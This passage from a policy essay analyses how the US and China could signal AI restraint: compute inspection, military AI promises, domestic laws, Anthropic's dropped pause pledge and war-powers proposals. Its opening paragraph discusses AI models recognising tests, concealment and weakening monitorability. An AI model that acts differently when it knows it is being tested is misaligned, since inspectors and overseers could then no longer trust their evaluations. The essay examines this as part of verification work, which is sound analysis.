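Inspectors might get around this by examining a random sample of the model's real work instead of setting it tests. They could also look for signs of concealment in its internal activity or training data. All of these checks require deep access to the model, its users' data or its developer's methods, so they face the same trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring may also get harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening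 in the AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, some faster than they had expected.

A model's ability to recognize tests does not affect chip counts or power meter readings. This is a practical argument for limiting compute rather than capability, even though better algorithms make compute limits looser every year.

### What a unilateral offer of inspection would prove

If one government invited the other's inspectors into its data centres without waiting for a treaty, the inspectors might only confirm that it was building the world's most powerful model as fast as it could. Openness would still make a surprise breakthrough harder, which should trouble a greedy state more than a security-seeking one. But the offer would be much more reassuring if it came with a limit for the inspectors to check, such as a year without new chips.

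Any government loses something when a rival learns its training methods, but only one that wants to cheat loses much when inspection makes cheating harder. Only a willingness to accept the second loss is therefore good evidence of restraint. The best offer would expose few secrets and close off many ways to cheat. Chip registries, factory visits and power meters come closer to this than opening the training code does, though opening the code might look braver.

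An inspection is also better evidence of a government's motives when the rival chooses what the inspectors see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of security-seeking governments and 30% of greedy ones would open one data centre of their own choosing. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so an observer who initially saw a 20% chance that the government was security-seeking should raise it to 25%. If 15% of security-seeking governments and 2% of greedy ones would let the rival choose any site at short notice and check every chip record, the ratio is 7.5, and the observer should go from 20% to 65%. Most security-seeking governments in this example would also refuse the tougher inspections, for fear of losing secrets, so a refusal should lower the observer's estimate only from 20% to 18%.

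The offer would require nothing from the other side, and it could be riskier than giving up missiles. When Soviet crews destroyed an SS-20, the United States did not acquire one, but a rival that learned a training method could use it to build a better model. That risk would make an American offer to open training code especially hard to defend at home. China might lose less by showing its methods if they were behind American ones, but would lose more by showing its chips while export controls lasted.

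The host can easily end inspection by unplugging the meters and sending the inspectors home. It cannot take back what they have learned, as Moscow could not after the private seismic monitoring, but their knowledge of AI would go out of date much faster than the seismologists' knowledge of rock. Patell and Guest also describe what they call the type shift problem, which is that a government's intentions may change because new people take office or because greater power tempts the old ones. Continuing inspection deals with this better than a single sacrifice does, because inspectors could notice a change of conduct. Expelling them would also warn the rival, but the warning would be useful only if the rival had time to respond.

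INF inspectors could count launchers, measure canisters and watch crews blow up missiles without learning how to build one. AI inspectors would find it hardest to avoid learning secrets when checking how a developer had trained its model. Accurate records at declared sites would also prove little about a hidden one, a problem the West faced with Soviet biological weapons. An early proposal in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would help governments judge how serious these gaps are. One team would plan how a state might evade inspection, and another would look for ways to catch it. The two governments could run such exercises before either opened a data centre to inspectors.

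An offer would also need support at home. Private companies own most of the leading American models, so Washington could not easily promise access to them without the companies' consent or a new law. Beijing would doubt a president's offer of foreign inspection if the companies could refuse the same inspection by their own government.

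## Renouncing military uses of AI

A government could promise not to use AI for certain military purposes without limiting its chips or training runs. It might keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, give up weapons that choose their own targets, stop using AI to attack other countries' computers, or keep the most capable general models away from its armed forces. A rival would learn much more from some of these promises than from others. The table gives rough ratings for American promises, and most of the ratings would be similar for Chinese ones.

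| | Human control of nuclear launch | No autonomous weapons | No AI in cyberattacks | No military use of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | High | High | Very high |
| Asymmetry | None: both sides have said it | High if Washington acted alone | High if Washington acted alone | Very high, because American models lead |
| Irreversibility | Low | Low for software, medium for scrapped vehicles | Low, except for software flaws already disclosed | Low |
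| Verifiability | Low | Low for software, higher for vehicles | Very low | Very low |
| Consistency with policy at home | Medium: presidents of both parties have backed human control | Low: the Pentagon is creating a command for unmanned warfare | Unclear: most operations are secret | Low: official policy is to win the AI race |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

When President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). An official Chinese summary made the same point, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President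 Biden's Meeting*, 2024). *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) calls the understanding a valuable precedent because it showed that the two countries can agree on questions of survival despite their security worries.

The statement is weak evidence of intentions, though. An aggressive government wants people to control its nuclear weapons about as much as a peaceful one does, since a software error could destroy either of them. A frightened government may have more reason to automate than an aggressive one, because it fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to ensure it could retaliate in that case. A government that refuses to make the promise may therefore be afraid rather than hostile.

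James Fearon, who distinguished sunk costs from tied hands, thinks nuclear powers have less to fear from AI than many people suppose. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because a well-prepared nuclear power could use decoys, act unpredictably and keep its systems off outside networks. If he is right, the United States and China can keep people in charge without giving up much, which is good for safety but makes a promise to do so less informative.

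The promise is also hard to check. A missile looks the same whether an officer or a program would give the order to fire it, and nuclear powers guard their launch procedures closely. The wording covers only the decision itself. A president with ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack might depend on software to judge whether the attack was real. He would still be making the decision, but with little besides the software's answer to base it on.

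Biden had only two months left in office, so Beijing had reason to wonder whether his successor would feel bound. Trump's understanding with Xi in November 2026 is modest evidence that the American position is more than one president's preference. But Bessent's account of it is ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the AI makes, and then that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). "SI" is the administration's term for advanced AI. A drone's decision to attack a single truck would fall under the first phrase but probably not the second.

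### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapon can find and attack a target without a person approving the attack. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

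*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Lex International, traces how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the protocol's main parts in square brackets, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On the last night, the majority gave up the protocol for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but attributes the final objections to Russia.

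Chinese officials can conclude little about American intentions from US opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons. A security-seeking United States that expected Russia to keep building these weapons would have good reason to oppose a ban. American support would have been weak evidence too, because when any one country can block a treaty, a greedy government can publicly support it and count on another to block it.

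The talks could still produce an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Without one, a government could claim to renounce them while keeping nearly all of its own. Activists cited by ABC News say armed drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. A government that renounced them now would have few to scrap, so its immediate loss would be smaller than if it had already reorganised its forces around them.

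### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is now reorganising its forces to use many more drones. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. A one-page memo of 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

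The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. Congress would have to authorise a new combatant command, and the Pentagon plans to consult lawmakers on the new powers by the end of December. But the memo's signatories, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They also want the services to create careers in robotics.

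None of this strictly contradicts what Trump and Xi agreed. An unmanned aircraft can have a human pilot on the ground, and a general can order a major operation that drones carry out by themselves. But a Chinese analyst checking whether American policy at home matches American words would reasonably pay more attention to the command. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects that actions will outweigh words when the two conflict, and that foreign observers will notice whatever fits their existing suspicions.

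The command would also create officers with a strong interest in keeping autonomous weapons. Bowen's argument about Soviet leaders suggests that this could make a later renunciation more believable, because a president who took the weapons away would have to overrule powerful people at home. But this is hardly a reason to build the command, since those people might well block the renunciation.

### The arms control dead zone

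Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two American political scientists, explain in the same volume why limits on military AI are so hard to verify. They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely a country's economy and armed forces use it. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely, and if it is also widespread, their inspections expose a great deal besides the weapons. AI has both problems, which puts it in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control.

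Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but it occupies a narrow part of the economy, so an inspector can study a power station closely and learn little about the country's aircraft or tanks. Inspecting a general AI model, its training data and where the army uses it could reveal information about both the country's defences and its leading industry. A ban on military uses therefore involves a worse trade-off between transparency and security than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count without knowing what every model does.

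Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to push other weapons towards the dead zone. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary one. Software also speeds up the conversion of civilian technology into weapons. Armies converted commercial drones during the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, and with AI this might take hours instead of months. Cruise missiles have long been easy to distinguish from civilian technology, but some now choose targets and plan routes with methods much like those in small commercial drones.

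Withdrawing river-crossing units, as Gorbachev promised in 1988, was a credible way to show restraint because the units were useful mainly for attack and American analysts could see them leave. If the United States deleted the targeting software from its drones, China could not confirm the change by satellite, because the drones would look the same and remain on the same airfields.

This difference could destroy the value of even a sincere renunciation. In the earlier example, 60% of security-seeking governments and 10% of greedy ones would withdraw their assault units, a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose the same proportions would really remove autonomous targeting from their drones, but another 50% of greedy governments would announce the removal without carrying it out. An observer would then see the announcement from 60% of each type, so the ratio would be 1 and the announcement would give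 no information about which type of government made it.

A government could follow the Soviet example more closely by giving up machines instead of software. For instance, uncrewed landing craft would be useful mainly for invading by sea, and satellites could photograph crews cutting them up. Under Montgomery's theory, the machines would have to suit attack much better than defence, but many drones suit both. Both an invader and a defender would want cheap drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

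### A cartel to make military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe think efforts to control AI itself will fail, so they would rather make its military uses easier to recognise. They use rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the two superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Anyone with a satellite could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made these choices for that purpose.

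They propose that the leading AI states and companies form a cartel to deliberately create similar differences. Members would put a digital watermark in every military AI system, run it on special chips or separate networks, and design it so that people could follow how it reached decisions. Members would also audit each other's compliance. Other countries would have to meet the same standards to obtain advanced military AI from members, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group require safeguards before they sell nuclear technology.

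Companies might join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells for more, and American chemical firms took part in the ban on chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, governments supply customs checks that companies could not provide themselves. AI companies that want military contracts could have similar reasons to accept a military standard.

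A watermark can show that a marked system is military, but the proposal has a serious weakness as a way of catching cheats, because a government that wanted to hide a weapon could leave the mark off. Inspectors would then have to examine supposedly civilian systems to find it, and the dead zone makes that kind of access dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe reply that standards adopted early make later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. But Iran had to hide buildings and nuclear material, while an AI cheat might only have to copy software onto an ordinary server.

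Vaynman and Volpe also admit that a cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought only a limited advantage, and the rules did not reveal companies' important secrets. They assume that the great powers will reach major AI milestones at nearly the same time. Governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage doubt this assumption, so they would probably find the cartel less acceptable as their fear grew.

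Joining the cartel would reveal little about a government's aims. Clearer labels would benefit states partly by letting rivals see their weapons and be deterred, which appeals to greedy and security-seeking states alike. The cartel might be more useful as preparation, because a later decision to withdraw some military systems would be easier to believe if each side could already recognise the other's.

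### Cyberattacks and the most capable models

A promise not to use AI in cyberattacks would be even harder to check, because attackers and defenders can use the same models and a victim may not know who attacked it. Even a year without attacks would prove little, since a patient aggressor would save its best methods for a war.

A government could show restraint more convincingly by disclosing the software flaws it finds. American agencies, for example, could use AI to search widely used software and report every serious flaw to the companies able to fix it, including Chinese ones. Once users had installed the repair, nobody could attack them through that flaw. Each disclosure would destroy a potential weapon, as Soviet crews destroyed the SS-20s, and an aggressor would lose more than a state that never meant to attack. Intelligence agencies in either kind of state would object, because they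 use such flaws for spying.

The hard part would again be knowing which flaws the United States had kept secret. Chinese researchers could run their own search and compare the results. If they found 50 flaws and 45 were already on the American list, they could infer that Washington was disclosing most of what a search like theirs would find. They still could not tell whether it was withholding flaws that only better American models could find, which an aggressor would most want to keep.

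A government that promised to keep the most capable general models out of its armed forces altogether would give up far more. Vaynman and Volpe compare AI to electricity, which armies use for almost everything. The government's army would lose the best models for supply, translation and medicine as well as for planning attacks. The promise could also rule out some safety work. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put a Claude model on a Top Secret system to help the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluate the risks. Very few governments of either type would make such a promise, so a refusal would reveal almost nothing about which type a government is.

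Nobody could easily verify this promise either. An AI company can refuse to sell to the military, but the government can turn to another supplier. Any army can also download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used.

### Which costs would reassure a rival

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made an early attempt to identify believable AI signals. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which includes a case study of military AI, applies the four kinds of cost that Quek describes:

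- Tied hands: public policy statements, votes in international bodies, and promises to test models.
- Sunk costs: licensing and registration rules for algorithms, and large investments in test facilities.
- Installment costs: continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for the use of chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs: investment in models whose workings people can interpret, and different design principles for systems that use AI.

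CSET defines costly signals by what a sender loses if it backs down or fails to keep its word. A public promise can constrain a government this way only if others can tell when it breaks the promise. Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons is a weak signal by this standard, because either government could probably automate part of its launch system without the other finding out.

To reassure a rival, a signal must also burden greedy states more than other states, and several of CSET's examples don't meet this condition. A test range for military AI costs a greedy state the same amount as any other, and an aggressor also wants weapons that work. Interpretable models would help any commander who needed to know why a system had chosen a target. Such investments are decent evidence that a government wants to avoid accidents, but weak evidence that it has given up aggression. Verification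 and chip accounting are better because they make secret violations harder.

CSET also warns that signals sent together can contradict each other, and recommends that officials discuss with competitors how each side would interpret them. At the September summit, Washington and Beijing agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their officers could use that work to settle whether "human involvement" means approving each attack or only ordering the operation, and what evidence of it each side would accept.

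## Domestic rules and company pledges as evidence of intent

Gorbachev's reforms at home persuaded some American officials of his intentions before he had destroyed any missiles. An AI rule could serve as evidence of intent, as glasnost did, only if its benefits depended little on what the rival does and the rule was connected to how the government intends to treat other countries. Few current rules meet both conditions.

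### Protecting children from chatbots

New rules in both countries aim to protect children from chatbots. On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a set of laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's governor signed a chatbot child safety law in October (Holt, 2026, *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*). China's rules on chatbots that imitate a human personality took effect on 15 July. They bar companies from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or provoke extreme emotional reactions (China Daily, 2026, *New rules on AI set to protect minors*).

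These rules have very high payoff independence. A rule against manipulative chatbots protects a child in California just as well whether or not China has one. But a government that wants to dominate its rivals also wants its children to be healthy, so these rules are about as weak a sign of peaceful aims as a joint statement of good intentions.

### American rules on the most capable models

Rules on developing frontier models, the most capable ones, bear more directly on what a rival fears, but Congress has passed very little AI legislation. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent.

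President Trump issued an executive order in June asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated this as a major change of policy. But the scheme is voluntary, and the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so it can hardly reassure foreign governments.

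Beijing might even find the order alarming, because it could give American national security agencies early access to the models that are best at cyberattacks. A security-seeking government would want this access to repair software before criminals attack it, while a greedy one would want it to attack first. The review also delays only a model's release, so the company can keep using the model for its own research during the review.

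California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). This is probably the nearest thing to glasnost in current AI law. Americans benefit from learning about accidents whatever China does, and a government that planned to surprise its rivals with AI would have some reason to dislike employees who can speak out. But California does not make American foreign policy, and the law covers companies and was not written to expose secret government projects.

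The federal government has been trying to limit state rules like California's. In December 2025 Trump issued an order seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard", quoted by WLF (2026). A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override state rules on the development of AI models, but not those on their use, for three years, according to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This would remove the state rules that matter most to a rival, though chatbot rules for children could largely survive. The draft would replace some of the lost rules with federal requirements on transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passed those requirements, Beijing would have better evidence of American intent than it has now, since a federal law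 would at least represent national policy.

### Chinese rules

China has regulated AI earlier and in more detail. Latham & Watkins, an American law firm, lists rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022, on synthetic media and generative AI from 2023, and on ethical review from March 2026. Under the July rules, companies must assess the safety of human-like chatbots and report to provincial regulators before launch. They must do so again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

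These obligations are binding, unlike Trump's 30-day review. But they mostly concern services companies offer to users, and earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data, as IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains. A peaceful Chinese government and one that wanted to dominate its neighbours would be about equally keen to control what chatbots tell Chinese citizens. American officials can therefore learn little about Chinese aims abroad from these rules.

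China's domestic rules are weak evidence that Beijing wants restraint, but fairly good evidence that it could impose restraint on its companies if it wanted to. Chinese regulators already make companies file assessments before launch, and they could extend that system to large training runs. A US president who promised the same oversight would first need a new law or the companies' consent.

### Why a law that slows development is hard to pass alone

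None of these rules limits how powerful a model a company may train. A law that did would be much more informative, because a government racing for dominance would strongly oppose it. But it would also have low payoff independence, because most of the benefit of slowing down comes from a safer race, which requires the rival to slow down too. Such a law may well fall below the 45% threshold in the independence model.

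Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of security-seeking governments and 5% of greedy ones would pass the law. Seeing the law should raise the observer's belief that the government is security-seeking from 20% to 60%, while seeing no law should lower it only to 16%. If fear of the rival reduced the 30% to 10%, the law would raise the belief only to 33%. Fear therefore makes the law rarer, and also less convincing, because greedy governments with some other motive make up a larger share of those that pass it.

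One such motive is fear of accidents. A government that thinks its own companies might lose control of an AI system benefits from slowing them down even if its rival does not slow down. This makes the law easier to pass without a matching commitment from the rival, but it also makes the law weaker evidence of peaceful intent, since an aggressive government can fear losing control of AI as much as a peaceful one does.

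### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Some of the strongest promises of restraint have come from companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out increasingly strict safeguards for increasingly dangerous capabilities. The company would pause if a model was about to reach the next capability level before the safeguards were ready. Among costly signals, this was mainly a case of tied hands, since Anthropic would damage its reputation if it broke its word.

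The pledge was never absolute. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

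On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

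Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever others do. Those protections do some good even if a competitor has none, and Anthropic had found their cost reasonable. It dropped its promise to pause; a pause would have done much less good if competitors continued. The company therefore kept the promise with high payoff independence and dropped the one with low independence, as the theory would predict of a well-meaning sender under competitive pressure. A greedy company might have done the same, so the change alone does not show which kind Anthropic is.

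Anthropic replaced the pledge with conditional ones. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could dramatically accelerate research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own safety matches or exceeds theirs. A single careless competitor, American or Chinese, would release it from the second promise. Both promises also depend on evidence about other companies that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

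### How easily a company can take a promise back

The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. The chief executive and the safety policy officer can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company. After the February revision, Anthropic issued three more versions by 26 May. Some of those changes may have been minor, but a rival government could not plan its defence around a document that changes so often.

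A pause pledge is also hard to verify. Anthropic (2026) explained that even its own staff could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, companies have released more powerful models. If a company can't tell when its own pledge requires a pause, a foreign observer has almost no chance of catching a breach. The old policy even gave Anthropic a reason not to investigate too closely, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced it to pause.

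Williams and Freund report that the withdrawal led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and think it better to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not follow. They also welcome its new public risk reports, but note that the company still largely judges its own progress. Their view of Anthropic's honesty is reasonable, but the episode is discouraging for anyone hoping to use pledges as reassurance, because the company gave up the promise before keeping it required any sacrifice. A government that promised to pause alone would face the same argument about competitors from its own generals.

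### Would Beijing treat a company's promise as America's?

CSET notes that the motives of AI companies may diverge from those of their home state. Foreign officials may not see the difference. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that outplayed humans at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

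A suspicious observer has good reason to treat a company's abilities, but not its promises, as the state's. The US government can buy what a company builds, and it has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. But a promise by one company's board does not bind the Pentagon or the company's competitors. Even if one company had fully kept a pledge to pause, Beijing would still have had to watch the other American developers.

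A withdrawn pledge can still affect how Beijing sees Washington. Anthropic attributed its withdrawal partly to "an anti-regulatory political climate" and to the lack of much progress in federal discussions of safety. A Chinese analyst could take this as evidence from an American insider that the state will not impose restraint that companies find too costly to adopt alone. Company pledges would reassure Beijing more if Congress wrote them into law, because they would then apply to every developer and no single board could cancel them.

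### Telling AI models to respect sovereignty

Patell and Guest suggest steps the American government could take on its own to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their models to behave. Developers would train their models to follow this principle, so that a model might refuse to help plan the overthrow of a foreign government. Officials could add a public process for changing the specification, and audits whenever someone removed the principle from a model.

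The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter, so it would give up little by writing the principle down again. Patell and Guest acknowledge that training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and that anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo the training. Chinese researchers could test the public version of a model but not a secret military copy. Even a model that refused to plan an attack might help invent technology that made one possible. Patell and Guest still see some value in the signal, but an aggressive government could send it almost as easily as a peaceful one.

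### Oversight of secret weapons

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs. The defense secretary can give some of these programs "waived" status, which means that only a few senior members and staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees are informed. Patell and Guest suggest banning this status for weapons derived from AI. The Pentagon could also promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. It could include its policy chief, who helps oversee the programs, in talks with rivals.

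Patell and Guest warn that these steps could draw attention to new weapons, since rivals may wonder whether a government that announces special rules for AI weapons is about to have some. Suppose Beijing sees a 5% chance that Washington is close to such a weapon, and thinks a government that is close would be four times as likely to announce the rules. The announcement should raise Beijing's estimate to about 17%. It could therefore make Beijing much more worried about American power while reassuring it only slightly about American intentions. Patell and Guest fear this could speed up competition or even provoke a preventive attack, though they think the benefits probably outweigh the danger because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive strategic advantage. Washington could reduce the danger by tightening oversight of all secret weapons programmes without mentioning AI.

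### Giving Congress more say over a first strike

Only Congress can formally declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking first. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days unless it authorizes them. Administrations have avoided even these limits by arguing that air strikes in Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and that those in Syria in 2018 did not amount to war under the Constitution. Patell and Guest want a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

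The wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording could miss an AI-enabled strike that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour. Covert action is another gap, because a president can sometimes tell only eight congressional leaders, or delay telling anyone. Patell and Guest propose setting a fixed deadline for notice and removing a provision that lets presidents keep extending the secrecy after 180 days.

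Of the proposals, a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike comes closest to glasnost. A country that never intends to strike first loses little by making a first strike harder, whatever its rival does, while an aggressor loses a good deal. The law would restrict attacks but not development, so it would avoid the main problem with slowing development unilaterally. A president who supported it would also give up personal power, which Bowen thinks makes a signal more believable. But Congress has rejected or ignored several such bills, and consultation might only delay a strike that most members supported.

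### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's most unusual idea is to put American chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies would still use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise by attacking a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

This would be a reducible cost. Under an equal stock cap, the United States would lose four fifths of its chips. It could instead put those chips in escrow and go on using them for as long as it kept its word. A security-seeking government would therefore lose much less than one that planned to break the promise, though the host might still steal model weights from the chips or seize them without cause.

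Patell and Guest see three difficulties:

- Timing: if the United States got its chips back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Leaving them abroad indefinitely while using them remotely would avoid this.
- Amount: a million H100s at $30,000 each would be worth $30 billion, or roughly 0.1% of a year's American output. A government that expected AI to bring it dominance might happily forfeit that. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or even depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more abundant.
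- Theft: a country strong enough to overwhelm its rival might also be able to take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host at the same time.

They describe escrow as speculative and very unlikely to win American support today.

### The four measures compared

The ratings below are rough and assume that the United States acted alone.

| | Sovereignty in model specifications | Oversight of secret AI weapons | Stronger congressional war powers | Chips in escrow abroad |
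|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Low to medium: some secrecy | Medium: presidents lose freedom to strike first | Low if Washington keeps its word, high if it does not |
| Asymmetry | High in form, but little to give up | High | High | High |
| Irreversibility | Low: developers can retrain the model | Low for a Pentagon policy, medium for a law | Medium: Congress would have to repeal the law | Medium to high: the host holds the chips, but Washington can buy more |
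| Verifiability | Low: secret models may differ | Low: rivals can read the rules but not the reports | High for the law, low for covert action | High for chips abroad, lower for those at home |
| Consistency with policy at home | Low: official policy is to win the AI race | Low: little sign of greater openness | Low: the administration said it needed no approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran | Low: Washington is tightening control over where chips go |

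Patell and Guest think any one measure would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough. It would matter which ones were combined. An aggressive president who accepted a sovereignty clause might also accept a promise about secret weapons, because both are easy to evade. War powers legislation and a large deposit of chips would be stronger evidence, since a government willing to fake the easier steps would have reason to refuse these.

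China could copy some measures more easily than others. Its regulators could use the assessments that companies already file to require a sovereignty principle in every public model. But a Chinese law requiring the legislature's consent to a first strike would reassure few Americans, because that legislature does not independently check Xi's power. Beijing would have to rely more on things outsiders could count, such as deposited chips, but export controls leave it with fewer chips to deposit.

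## Where the comparison breaks down

No American or Chinese leader faces quite the same conditions as Gorbachev did. He led a country in decline, gave up weapons that earned no money, and took about four years to win over most of Washington. In Beijing he is now the standard example of how a communist leader can lose everything. Most of these differences make reassurance harder in AI, but a few make it easier.

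### Rising and declining powers

Yoder points out that a hostile state has the most reason to fake cooperation while its power is growing. If it showed its aims early, other states could try to stop its rise, and stronger states can punish it for behaving badly while it is weak. Its rivals therefore learn little from its good conduct. Other states have less need to know what a declining state wants, because it becomes less dangerous over time and probably showed its aims when it was strongest.

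Yoder's main example is China. In the early 2000s it mostly cooperated with the United States, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same to keep its economy growing. He thinks Beijing has since gone from playing down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea to stressing its willingness to fight for them. American officials who remember that change would have reason to distrust new Chinese moderation on AI.

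If a small lead in AI tends to grow, the United States would be both the stronger power and the rising one, and Chinese officials could suspect it of showing restraint only until its lead was safe.

In the earlier example of Kydd's game, with trust at 0.2, only a first choice between about 37% and 40% of the size of the second could distinguish a greedy state from a security-seeking one. If growing power doubled what the greedy state could gain from its later betrayal, from 1.5 to 3, the greedy state would fake a first choice up to 73% of the size of the second. No step that a security-seeking state dared to take would then reveal the difference.

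Yoder allows that rising states can sometimes reassure others. In formal models, their signals often still carry some information, and the other side can make those signals more informative. It can apply limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that a hostile one gains less by pretending to be friendly. It can also pull back from a region and watch how the rising state uses its new freedom. In AI, Washington might hold its chip controls at a fixed, moderate level, or relax them for one type of chip and see what Chinese developers do with it.

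### Why a large sacrifice may prove nothing

Patell and Guest go further. They prove that if a decisive strategic advantage is coming, no sunk cost can separate a security-seeking state from a greedy one. Their game has three steps, told here with the United States in the lead:

1. The United States pays a price, m, to show restraint.
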